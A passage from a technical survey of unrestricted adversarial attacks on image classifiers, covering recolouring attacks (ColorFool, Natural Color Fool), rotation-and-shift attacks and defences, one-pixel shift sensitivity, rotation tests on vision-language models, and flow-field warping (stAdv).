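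The two pictures in a pair also seem to have come from different photographs. Workers picked altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time and altered pictures of photocopiers only 27% of the time, even when an ordinary gradient attack had made only tiny changes. Such a gap would be very unlikely if they were comparing two versions of one photograph. So the study tested whether a recoloured picture seems less real than some other picture at a three-second glance. It did not test whether people could tell a recoloured picture from its original, or whether they would suspect an edit with more time to look.

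### ColorFool: a short list of rules

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, write the rule down directly. They name four kinds of region whose colours people are sensitive to (people, vegetation, sky and water) and let everything else take any colour. Their attack needs only the victim's label:

1. Divide the picture into regions with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of thing, and sort the regions into sensitive and non-sensitive.
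2. Convert the picture to CIELAB and draw random shifts of a\* and b\*. People get no shift. The range for vegetation leads towards green and yellow, and the ranges for sky and water lead towards green and blue. Other regions can get any shift.
3. Multiply the shifts by $n/N$, where $n$ is the number of the trial and $N$ the maximum, and add them to the regions. Leave lightness alone.
4. Convert the picture back to RGB and run the victim model. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the next $n$.

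The scaling in step 3 keeps the colour changes small in early trials, much as the HSV colour-shift attack starts with small changes in saturation. But ColorFool adds to a\* and b\* instead of rotating the hue, so it can tint a white wall, which a hue shift can't. The published formula applies the same shift to all non-sensitive regions, so the colours of a sofa, a dog and a banana in one photograph all change by the same amount in the same direction.

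On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed the label in 91.7% of cases for ResNet-50, 93.4% for ResNet-18 and 99.5% for AlexNet, an older and weaker network. A version without the rules protecting sensitive regions, such as faces and skies, scored 94.8%, 95.4% and 99.8%, so the rules lowered the success rate by at most about three points. ColorFool's images transferred less well between models than those from the HSV colour-shift attack, which recolours the whole picture. Images made for ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's label 34.8% of the time with ColorFool and 54.0% with the HSV attack. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that the HSV attack also alters the regions most informative for classification.

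Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found that simple image filters (JPEG compression, median blurring and a reduction in the number of colour levels) did little against ColorFool. Even after the most effective filter, more than 60% of the images still fooled each network on every dataset, probably because these filters remove fine speckle, whereas ColorFool changes the colour of whole regions. On CIFAR-10, a network that combined adversarial training with another defence was fooled by 99.9% of ColorFool images, compared with 50.0% for a repeated gradient attack on pixels.

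The evidence that the colours look natural is much weaker. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran no study with viewers and relied on NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph's quality. On ImageNet, ColorFool images made for ResNet-50 scored 5.24, and the originals scored 5.23. But the version without colour rules also scored 5.24, although the paper describes its colours as unrealistic, so these scores are no evidence that the rules make the colours natural. The HSV colour-shift images scored lower on ImageNet, at 4.80, but on CIFAR-10 they scored higher than the originals.

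### Natural Color Fool: colours measured from real scenes

The attack in *Natural Color Fool*, called NCF from here on, replaces hand-written ranges with measurements. Its library comes from ADE20K, a dataset of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 kinds of object, the library holds 20 colour distributions, each taken from a real example. An attacker uses it together with a substitute model:

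1. Segment the picture and draw one of the 20 distributions at random for each kind of object in it.
2. Merge the draws into a single target distribution $H$, with each weighted by the area that the object covers.
3. Recolour the whole picture so that its overall colours match $H$.
4. Do this 50 times and keep the version that misleads the substitute most.
5. Fine-tune the recolouring in 15 gradient steps.
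6. Repeat everything ten times from new draws and return the best result.

Step 3 uses a linear map in CIELAB,

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H,$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colours of the picture and of the target, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ describe how the colours spread around them. Step 5 may change each of the nine numbers in $T$ by up to 0.2.

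The attack applies the same map to every pixel, so an object may not get the colours drawn for it. For example, ignoring the other two axes, a picture might be half skin, with a\* at +15, and half deep red curtain, at +45. The library might supply +15 for the skin, which leaves it unchanged, and −15, a green, for the curtain, both of which are plausible. The picture's average is 30 and the target's is 0, and the spread is the same in both, so $T = 1$ and the map subtracts 30 from every pixel. This turns the face green, at −15, and moves the curtain to +15, the value meant for the skin. With all three axes the result is harder to predict, but the map still doesn't depend on which object a pixel belongs to.

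NCF's strength is transfer. *Natural Color Fool* reports these error rates on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with images made for ResNet-18 and tested on other networks. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers, which have a different design from the rest:

| Images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.4% | 7.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| HSV colour shift | 46.9% | 37.0% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
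| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 22.9% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| NCF | 72.1% | 66.7% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they include each network's mistakes on unaltered photographs. Among images that the network had originally classified correctly, NCF succeeded on at least 64% for ResNet-50 and at least 29% for DeiT-S. On ResNet-18 itself, the error rate was 92.9% with NCF, 93.0% with ColorFool and 100% with cAdv.

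Some of the transfer needs no optimisation. In a test with Inception-v3 as the substitute, one random draw from the library raised ResNet-18's error from 16.1% to 34.8%. Keeping the best of 50 draws raised it to 43.8%, and the fine-tuning and restarts raised it to 57.7%.

The same paper tested how the attacks fare when someone compresses the images as JPEGs or removes their colour. The substitute was Inception-v3, and the figures are again error rates, for VGG-19:

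| Images | No defence | JPEG | Converted to grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 11.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% |
| HSV colour shift | 45.8% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.1% |
| NCF | 57.7% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

*Natural Color Fool* concludes that defences such as JPEG compression make its attack, NCF, transfer better, but most of the improvement comes from the damage that compression does to any picture. Among images that VGG-19 classifies correctly without the attack, NCF's success rate was at least 52% without JPEG and 55% with it, so compression made little difference.

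Converting the images to grey removed nearly all of cAdv's effect, as expected, since cAdv changes a\* and b\* but not lightness. NCF kept more of its effect, probably because its map can also change lightness. A serious drawback of this defence is that VGG-19 gets more than a quarter of untouched pictures wrong once they are grey.

As evidence that the images look natural, the paper again gives examples and NIMA scores, but no study with viewers. NCF's images scored 4.94 for technical quality and 4.36 for aesthetics, compared with 5.03 and 4.46 for the originals.

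### When a plausible colour is wrong

A colour that is common for a kind of object can still be wrong in a particular photograph, most obviously because of the light. Suppose the sky at sunset has a\* values from 10 to 30 and b\* values from 20 to 50, which are oranges. ColorFool then allows shifts of −138 to −30 in a\* and −148 to −50 in b\*. At full strength, every shift in these ranges moves the whole sky to the green-blue side. Blue is a natural colour for a sky, but the people on the beach, whom the attack does not recolour, are still lit orange. Early trials use scaled-down shifts that may leave the sky orange, so the mismatch is worst in pictures that are hard to attack and need later trials.

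ColorFool also draws separate colour shifts for sky and water, so a lake may stop matching the sky it reflects. Segmentation errors can leave a coloured fringe where two regions meet. ColorFool has only four sensitive categories, so it treats bananas and fire engines as non-sensitive, although most people would be surprised to see a purple one.

cAdv is better placed in principle, because its colouring network takes in the whole photograph, including cues about the scene and the light. But that network learned to produce natural colours from honest hints. The attack is free to change the hints, and it keeps changing them until a classifier fails. The appendix to *Natural Color Fool* notes odd patches of colour in cAdv images and distorted colours in ColorFool's non-sensitive regions.

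Odd colours can also be common in adversarial examples even if the rule rarely allows them, because searching for errors favours them. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the recolourings that a rule permits look wrong to people, and that these fool the model 60% of the time, while the rest fool it 10% of the time. Then 3% of all permitted recolourings fool the model and look wrong, while 9.5% fool it and look fine, so about a quarter of the successful attacks look wrong. The same effect occurs whenever unusual colours fool the model more often than ordinary ones do.

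Fazlija and colleagues recruited independent raters, who judged images from both cAdv and NCF to be modified. But papers on newer attacks still assume that dropping the pixel limit helps to hide a change. For example, *IDATA* (2026), which describes an attack built on a diffusion model (a type of image generator), says unrestricted attacks have "better imperceptibility".

A naturalness rule can also become a number, so that a program can measure how far a picture breaks it. Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, built such a score to protect black-and-white pictures from unauthorised colouring. They add small changes to a grey image so that colouring software gives it absurd colours. To measure absurdity, they collected the a\* and b\* values of objects under 3,032 labels in ImageNet photographs and fitted a statistical model of the usual colours to each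 label. The score averages two terms over the labelled pixels $\Omega$:

$$\mathrm{CaCDD} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} \Big(\log(1 + D(p)) + \lambda H(p)\Big).$$

$D(p)$ measures how far the pixel's colour is from the usual colours for its label, allowing for how much those colours vary. $H(p)$ measures how far its hue points in the wrong direction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this second term. When Nii and colleagues attacked one colouring program, the average score of its output rose from 1.26 to 3.05.

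An attacker who wants natural colours could instead keep the score low while searching for a wrong label. This would give the attack a limit that others could check and compare, which ColorFool and NCF lack. But Nii and colleagues leave studies with viewers to future work, and the score judges each pixel only by its colour and label. A wall that is blue on the left and yellow on the right would still get a low score if both colours are common for walls.

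## How do small rotations and shifts fool a classifier?

Unlike recolouring, rotating or shifting an image moves its outlines and keeps its colours. Just three numbers (an angle, a distance sideways and a distance up or down) describe the change completely, so an attacker can try hundreds of combinations. When Engstrom and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 92.6% to 2.8%.

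### Moving every pixel at once

Let $(u, v)$ be the position of a pixel, measured from the centre of the picture. The attack turns the picture by an angle $\theta$ and then slides it by $\delta u$ and $\delta v$, which sends the pixel to a new position $(u', v')$:

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

A shift moves all pixels by the same distance, but a rotation by angle $\theta$ leaves the centre fixed and moves a point at distance $r$ from it by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, a corner is about 211 pixels from the centre. A 5° rotation moves the corner about 18 pixels, the middle of an edge 13 pixels, and a point ten pixels from the centre less than one. At 30°, the corner moves 109 pixels. Pixel norms compare values at fixed positions, so they give very large distances for such changes.

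The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the software works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point of the original belongs there. It then uses *bilinear interpolation*, which averages the four pixels around that point and gives more weight to the closer ones. After a 5° turn, for example, the pixel ten columns to the right of the centre gets its content from a point 9.96 columns and 0.87 rows from the centre. The nearest original pixel contributes 84%, the next 12%, and the other two share 4%.

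The averaging blurs fine detail. If black and white stripes are each one pixel wide, sliding them sideways by half a pixel makes every new pixel half black and half white, so the stripes turn grey. A rotation therefore also softens the picture slightly.

### The smallest transformation that works

According to Engstrom and colleagues, the first to show that small rotations and shifts fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*. They scored a classifier $f$ on an image $I$ by the smallest transformation that changes its answer:

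$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I).$$

Here $\tau$ is a shift, a rotation, a change of size or a combination of these, $I_\tau$ is the transformed image, and $e$ is the transformation that leaves the image unchanged. Dividing by $\|I\|$, the L2 length of the image, makes bright and dark images comparable. A higher score means a more resistant classifier.

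The difficulty lies in the distance $d$. Degrees and pixels have no common unit, and the L2 distance between two pictures stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position. Take a white line on black, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel sideways changes 40 values by 1, an L2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. Moving it ten pixels also gives 6.3. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small L2 changes along the way,

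$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \Big\| \, dt,$$

where $\gamma$ is a gradual route from the original to the transformed picture. The distance $d$ is the length of the shortest such route, which mathematicians call the *geodesic distance*. If the line can only slide, it has travelled 6.3 after one pixel and 63 after ten.

To find the smallest transformation that fools the classifier, the program lays out a grid of transformations in steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9° for rotations and a tenth of the picture's size for scaling. It starts from the unchanged picture, tries transformations in order of increasing distance from it, and stops at the first one that changes the label.

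Classifiers with similar accuracy can have different resistance scores. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier with hand-designed features had almost the same error rate (0.7% and 0.8%), but scored 1.7 and 2.1 for resistance to shifts. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased its resistance. Even so, the three-layer network was easy to fool. For images with an average score or lower, Fawzi and Frossard call the difference between the original and the fooling version "hardly perceptible". They judged this from sample pictures and did not ask viewers.

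*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) describes a faster search, ManiFool, which replaces the grid with gradient steps. Each step moves the image toward the point where the label changes, then replaces it with the nearest image that a permitted transformation can produce. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool comes close to the true minimum, because following gradients worked poorly in their own experiments.

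### Trying 775 positions

Engstrom and colleagues set limits that are easier to picture than a geodesic distance. The attacker may turn the image by up to 30° either way and slide it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They searched this range in three ways:

- The *gradient attack* starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, adjusting the three numbers instead of the pixels.
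- The *worst-of-10 attack* draws ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- The *grid attack* tries 31 angles, five sideways shifts and five vertical ones in every combination, 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings in all.

The gradient attack needs the model's internals, while the other two need only its outputs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of ordinary networks, including a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

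| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Grid, both | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid includes the unchanged image, so any image the network already got wrong also counts as wrong under attack. The attack's success rates can therefore be calculated from the accuracies, and they are 97% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. Within these limits, rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does, and combining the two lowers it most.

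The ImageNet network is resistant partly because it is normally trained on randomly cropped pictures, which vary the object's position. Without random crops in training, accuracy under the grid attack was only 16.5%.

These figures are upper bounds, like all robust accuracies. The ImageNet grid has steps of 12 pixels and 2°, so a setting between two grid points may fool the network even when neither point does.

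### Why ten guesses beat the gradient

On ImageNet, using 200 gradient steps to choose a rotation and shift lowered accuracy about as much as picking one at random, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy slightly less. For small pixel changes, however, projected gradient descent is the standard attack, and its runs end at similar losses wherever they start.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images to find the reason. The plots show many peaks, most of them low. Suppose an image has a low peak at 6° and a much higher one at −22°, and only the higher one changes the label. A search that starts at 4° climbs to 6° and stops, because every small step from there lowers the loss. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction.

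A search over pixels is less likely to get stuck at a low peak, because it can move in thousands of directions and a point is unlikely to be a peak in all of them. A search over rotations and shifts has only three directions, so low peaks are much harder to escape.

Random guessing can't get stuck, and it works well on images where many settings fool the model. If a fifth of the settings do, ten guesses find one 89% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time if only one setting in a hundred does. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few such settings, while a sizeable minority fooled the model on 20% or more of the grid.

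The accuracies show the same unevenness. The network classified 47.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly at all ten random settings of rotation and shift. If every photograph had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly at each setting, independently of the others, only about 1% would have been classified correctly at all ten. A researcher who tested this network only with gradient-based attacks would measure twice the robust accuracy that remains under the grid attack.

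### Black corners, lost edges and pixel training

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves gaps, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The network might fail because part of the object is missing or because its training images had no black triangles.

To test whether cropping caused the errors, they trained networks on images with a black border wide enough that rotations and shifts cut off none of the picture. The grid attack still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. Cropping is therefore not the main cause, though it may explain some of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10. Against shifts alone, the network trained with borders kept 83.4% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 66.2% for the one trained without them.

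To test the effect of the black triangles, they filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid attack was 5.4% with mirrored edges and 8.1% with black ones, so removing the black did not help. (The 8.1% differs from the 2.8% in the main results, although the paper gives the same set-up for both.) The filling did matter for networks trained on rotated images. One trained with black gaps kept 59.9% accuracy when the attack also left black gaps but only 40.6% when the gaps were mirrored, so it had partly learned to cope with one kind of edge.

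Adversarial training against L∞ changes did not help either. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.0% under the grid attack. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network did worse than the ordinary one, with accuracies of 1.2% and 26.0%. When an attacker combined L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that resistance to pixel changes is largely separate from resistance to rotations and shifts.

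### Training on the worst of ten

An obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. This nearly solves the problem on MNIST, where accuracy under the grid attack rises from 26.0% to 95.8%. It also helps a lot on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raises accuracy under attack by 1.5 points and lowers accuracy on untouched photographs by ten points.

Engstrom and colleagues did better by choosing harder examples. Each time the training program reaches an image, it tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with the worst-of-10 attack instead of gradient steps. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training, and a full grid search for every image would be far too slow.

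They also tried *majority voting*, which needs no retraining. The program makes several randomly altered copies of the incoming picture, turned by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the settings that fool the network are scattered, most of the copies will land on harmless ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last row refers to training on a slightly wider range, up to 40° and about 13%:

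| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 76.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random settings | 90.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Worst of ten, wider | 91.0 | 71.2 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

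Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering accuracy on untouched photographs. Voting adds a few more points, but it can't make up for a network's poor accuracy on tilted pictures. With voting, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored only 80.4% on untouched images, because every copy used in the vote is slightly turned or moved.

The best ImageNet result still leaves more than four in ten photographs misclassified. The networks were also trained and attacked with the same three kinds of movement, so the gains may not carry over to stretching or bending. The results don't guarantee anything about settings between the grid points either; such a guarantee would require one of the certified defences.

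### Shifts of a single pixel

A network can change its label for a picture that moves by just one pixel. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) compared each network's top label for 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after a one-pixel move. They didn't search for a direction that would change the label. When they moved a cropping window across the photograph, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it there, the label changed in up to 29% of cases. Some of these changes were from one wrong label to another, so the figures aren't attack success rates.

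The result is surprising because convolutional networks seem built to ignore position. They slide small pattern detectors across the picture and record how strongly each one responds at every place. If the picture moves, the map of responses moves with it, and the sum over the map stays the same. But to save computation, most networks keep the responses from only some positions, such as every second one, at several layers.

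Suppose a detector responds with strength 1 at position 6 and nowhere else, and the network keeps only the even positions and adds up their responses. The sum is 1. If the picture moves by one pixel, the response moves to position 7, the network discards it, and the sum is 0. A broader response avoids this. With strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at positions 5, 6 and 7, the even positions add up to 1. After the move, positions 6 and 8 hold 0.5 each, and the sum is still 1.

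Azulay and Weiss explain this with the classical sampling theorem. A signal with fine detail needs closely spaced samples, and sampling it too coarsely distorts it (*aliasing*). In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, the discarding steps together reduce the sampling by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the theory guarantees an unchanged answer for only one shift in 3,600. Training on randomly cropped pictures doesn't fully make up for this, because the network learns to ignore position only for pictures similar to those it trained on.

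A later experiment supports the explanation. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a vision transformer so that almost no aliasing occurs. They let an attacker choose among 169 shifts of up to six pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. The accuracy of the original network, XCiT-Small, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while that of the rebuilt network fell from 81.8% to 81.3%. The rebuilt network also did better than the other networks they tested when the shifts imitated a moving camera, with no wraparound. However, training it took 487 hours instead of 69.

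Very large training sets help less than one might expect. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut windows of 224 by 224 pixels from slightly larger photographs and let an attacker move the window. The table gives the share of images that kept their label under the worst move:

| Network | Shift of 1 pixel | Shift of 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% |
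| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 85.7% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are general-purpose image networks trained on huge collections of pictures. DINOv2 does better than the older ResNet-50, but one in 15 of its labels still changes when the window moves by one pixel.

Shifman and Weiss also report a more alarming figure of about 40% for a one-pixel move, but it comes from a stricter test. They used the network's internal features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The closest match may change from one golf ball to another even though the network still labels the image "golf ball".

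Their remedy uses a fixed rule to crop the picture to a smaller window before the network classifies it. A picture and its shifted copy contain nearly the same set of smaller windows, so the rule usually picks the same one from both. With DINOv2, this raised the share of labels that stay the same after a one-pixel shift to 98.7%, but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. The argument doesn't extend to rotation, because a rotated copy doesn't contain the same windows. These newer experiments tested only shifts, so a current classifier's accuracy under the worst of 775 rotations and shifts could be well above or below the older ResNet-50's 31.4%.

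### What a viewer would notice

People have little trouble recognising a tilted object. In *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, participants named pictures of objects correctly 84% to 92% of the time depending on the angle, but rotation had no systematic effect on accuracy. Naming took 0.67 milliseconds longer per degree of rotation, or about 20 milliseconds at 30° and 121 at 180°. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* reports a similar result for images shown for roughly a tenth of a second. Participants detected upright objects 86% of the time and rotated ones 83%, a difference that could be due to chance, and took 12 milliseconds longer with the rotated ones.

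Even that delay may not mean that recognition is harder. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’* suggests that people identify the object first and then spend the extra time checking its orientation. A viewer can't know which way to turn an object back in the mind before recognising it. Taken together, these experiments make it safe to assume that a 30° rotation preserves the label for everyday objects. (Digits and letters are riskier, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9.)

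A rotation can be easy to see even when it preserves the label. Rotating a square picture by 30° within its original frame leaves about 15% of the frame black, and even a 5° rotation leaves 4% black. An attacker can crop the black away, but the largest upright square inside a picture rotated by 30° covers only 54% of the original area. At 5° it covers 85%, and someone without the original would probably not suspect that anything was missing.

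But cropping doesn't straighten the scene. After a 5° rotation, a level horizon rises by 26 pixels across a 299-pixel-wide picture, and buildings and door frames lean by the same angle. A close-up of a flower or an overhead shot of a plate gives the viewer much less evidence of the rotation.

Vision research suggests that people are good at judging whether a scene is upright. In *Psychophysical study of image orientation perception*, by Luo, Crandall and colleagues (2003), observers judged the orientation of 1,000 photographs, with close to 98% accuracy for typical images at high resolution. In *A tilt after-effect for images of buildings*, by Ismail, Solomon and colleagues (2016), participants looked at slightly tilted houses, and other houses then seemed to lean the opposite way. The visual system therefore registers even a slight tilt of a whole scene. *Postural adjustment as a function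 of scene orientation* raises the possibility that vision is most sensitive to departures from upright, though its experiments measured posture and perceived vertical. None of these studies gives the number of degrees a photograph must be tilted before a viewer notices.

Someone who notices a tilt may still not suspect an edit, because people often hold cameras crookedly. If the attacker crops away the black corners left by the rotation, a 3° tilt may well pass as an accident, but a 30° tilt looks deliberate.

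The 2.8% and 31.4% accuracies cover rotations up to 30°, and the attack accepts any setting that fools the classifier, so they don't measure how many images would fail under a tilt that viewers wouldn't notice. The smallest transformations that Fawzi and Frossard looked for, and the one-pixel shifts of Azulay and Weiss, are much more likely to go unnoticed.

### Rotation and vision-language models

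Researchers have recently tested rotation on vision-language models, mostly to find out whether the models can recognise it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked them to identify the angle. GPT-4o was right on 99% of upright pictures and 93% of upside-down ones, but on only 69% of those rotated by 90° and 19% of those rotated by 270°. No model, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, reliably distinguished 90° from 270°, while the human evaluators averaged above 97% at every angle. When Niu and colleagues trained a model further on the task, its accuracy at 90° rose when its accuracy at 270° fell, and vice versa.

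Models do even worse with smaller differences in angle. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 12 models could nearly always tell that an object had rotated between two views, but did little better than guessing when estimating roughly how far. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time. A simple statistical readout of a model's internal features did better than the model's answers, so the features contain some information that the model doesn't use in its answers.

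A model can misjudge a photograph's angle and still recognise the dog in it. Failing these tests is therefore not evidence that rotation would make the model misidentify what a picture shows.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, came closer to testing recognition. They showed pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the share of true pairs that two models accepted, with photographs and sketches turned by 90°, 180° or 270° and the characters, from 50 scripts, by 10° to 90°:

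| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |

The smaller open models rejected almost every pair, and Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.5% of the true photograph pairs. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar content than on geometry. They also found that models did better when asked whether two images contained the same object than when asked about a rotation, so some failures come from trouble with the idea of rotation rather than with recognising the object.

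Predicting what text will look like after a rotation is another separate skill. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models what a short string would become when turned 180°, without showing them the result. For example, "pou" becomes "nod". Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly in either position but predicted the result correctly for only 0.3%. The best of nine models predicted 6.1% correctly. The turned strings consist of ordinary upright characters, so the high reading scores don't show that the models can read tilted text.

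To test whether rotation fools a vision-language model, a researcher would ask the same question about a photograph at many angles and count the photograph as a failure if any angle turned a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-5.2's 99% on photographs is encouraging, but it is an average over three fixed angles. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network kept 63.4% accuracy under one random rotation and shift, but half that under the worst combination found by searching.

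## How do attacks bend an image locally?

A rotation or a shift moves every pixel by the same three-parameter rule. A local warp gives each pixel its own displacement, so an outline can bulge in one place and shrink in another. The attack changes only where in the original image each pixel gets its colour, without adding anything to the pixel's value.

### Flow fields

A *flow field* lists these displacements, one pair of numbers $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ for each pixel of the new image. The pixel at $(u', v')$ takes its colour from the point $(u, v) = (u' + \Delta u,\; v' + \Delta v)$ of the original. An attack that warps a 32-by-32 image can therefore adjust 2,048 numbers, compared with 3,072 for an attack that changes its colour values.

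The source point usually falls between pixels, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, as it does for rotations. With $N(u,v)$ for the four surrounding pixels, the new value is

$$x'(u',v') = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)(1-|v-v_q|).$$

Suppose the new pixel is at column 10, row 10, and its displacement is (0.3, −0.4), a move of half a pixel. Its source is then column 10.3, row 9.6:

| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
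|---|---|---|---|
| Column 10, row 9 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.056 |
| Column 11, row 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Column 10, row 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.126 |
| Column 11, row 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.162 |

The contributions add up to 0.44. The pixel's brightness was 0.3 before, so moving its source by half a pixel changed its brightness by 0.14, more than four times the common L∞ limit of 8/255.

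The change is this large because the pixel lies next to an edge. If all four neighbours had the same brightness, the displacement would have no effect. The new value always lies between the lowest and highest of the four, so a warp can't produce a speck that is brighter or darker than everything around it.

Because the weights change smoothly with the displacement, an attacker can use gradients. In the example, moving the source another hundredth of a pixel to the right raises the brightness by 0.006. The program multiplies this slope by the model's gradient for the pixel to find which way to move the source.

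### stAdv and its smoothness penalty

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack stAdv, which searches for a flow field $f$ that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau\, L_{\text{flow}}(f), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \max\!\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\big).$$

As in the attack of Carlini and Wagner, $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ reaches zero once the chosen label has the highest score. The second term replaces the usual pixel norm. It compares the displacement of every pixel $p$ with those of its neighbours $N(p)$:

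$$L_{\text{flow}}(f) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}.$$

If five pixels in a row have sideways displacements of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they take their colours from positions 1, 2.25, 3.5, 4.75 and 6, so the row is slightly compressed but stays in order. The differences between neighbours add up to 1 (counting each pair once). If the displacements are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the pixels take their colours from positions 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5. Two original pixels vanish and two appear twice, which would make a texture look scrambled and an outline ragged. These differences add up to 4, so the penalty steers the search away from such noise.

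The penalty allows warps that are not smooth. For displacements of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the differences between neighbours add up to 1, the same total as for a gradual bend from 0 to 1, so a sudden break gets the same penalty. Sliding the entire picture by ten pixels gets no penalty, because no pixel moves relative to its neighbours. *STBA* (2024), a black-box attack that reuses the penalty, adds a separate budget for the flow that starts small and changes during the search.

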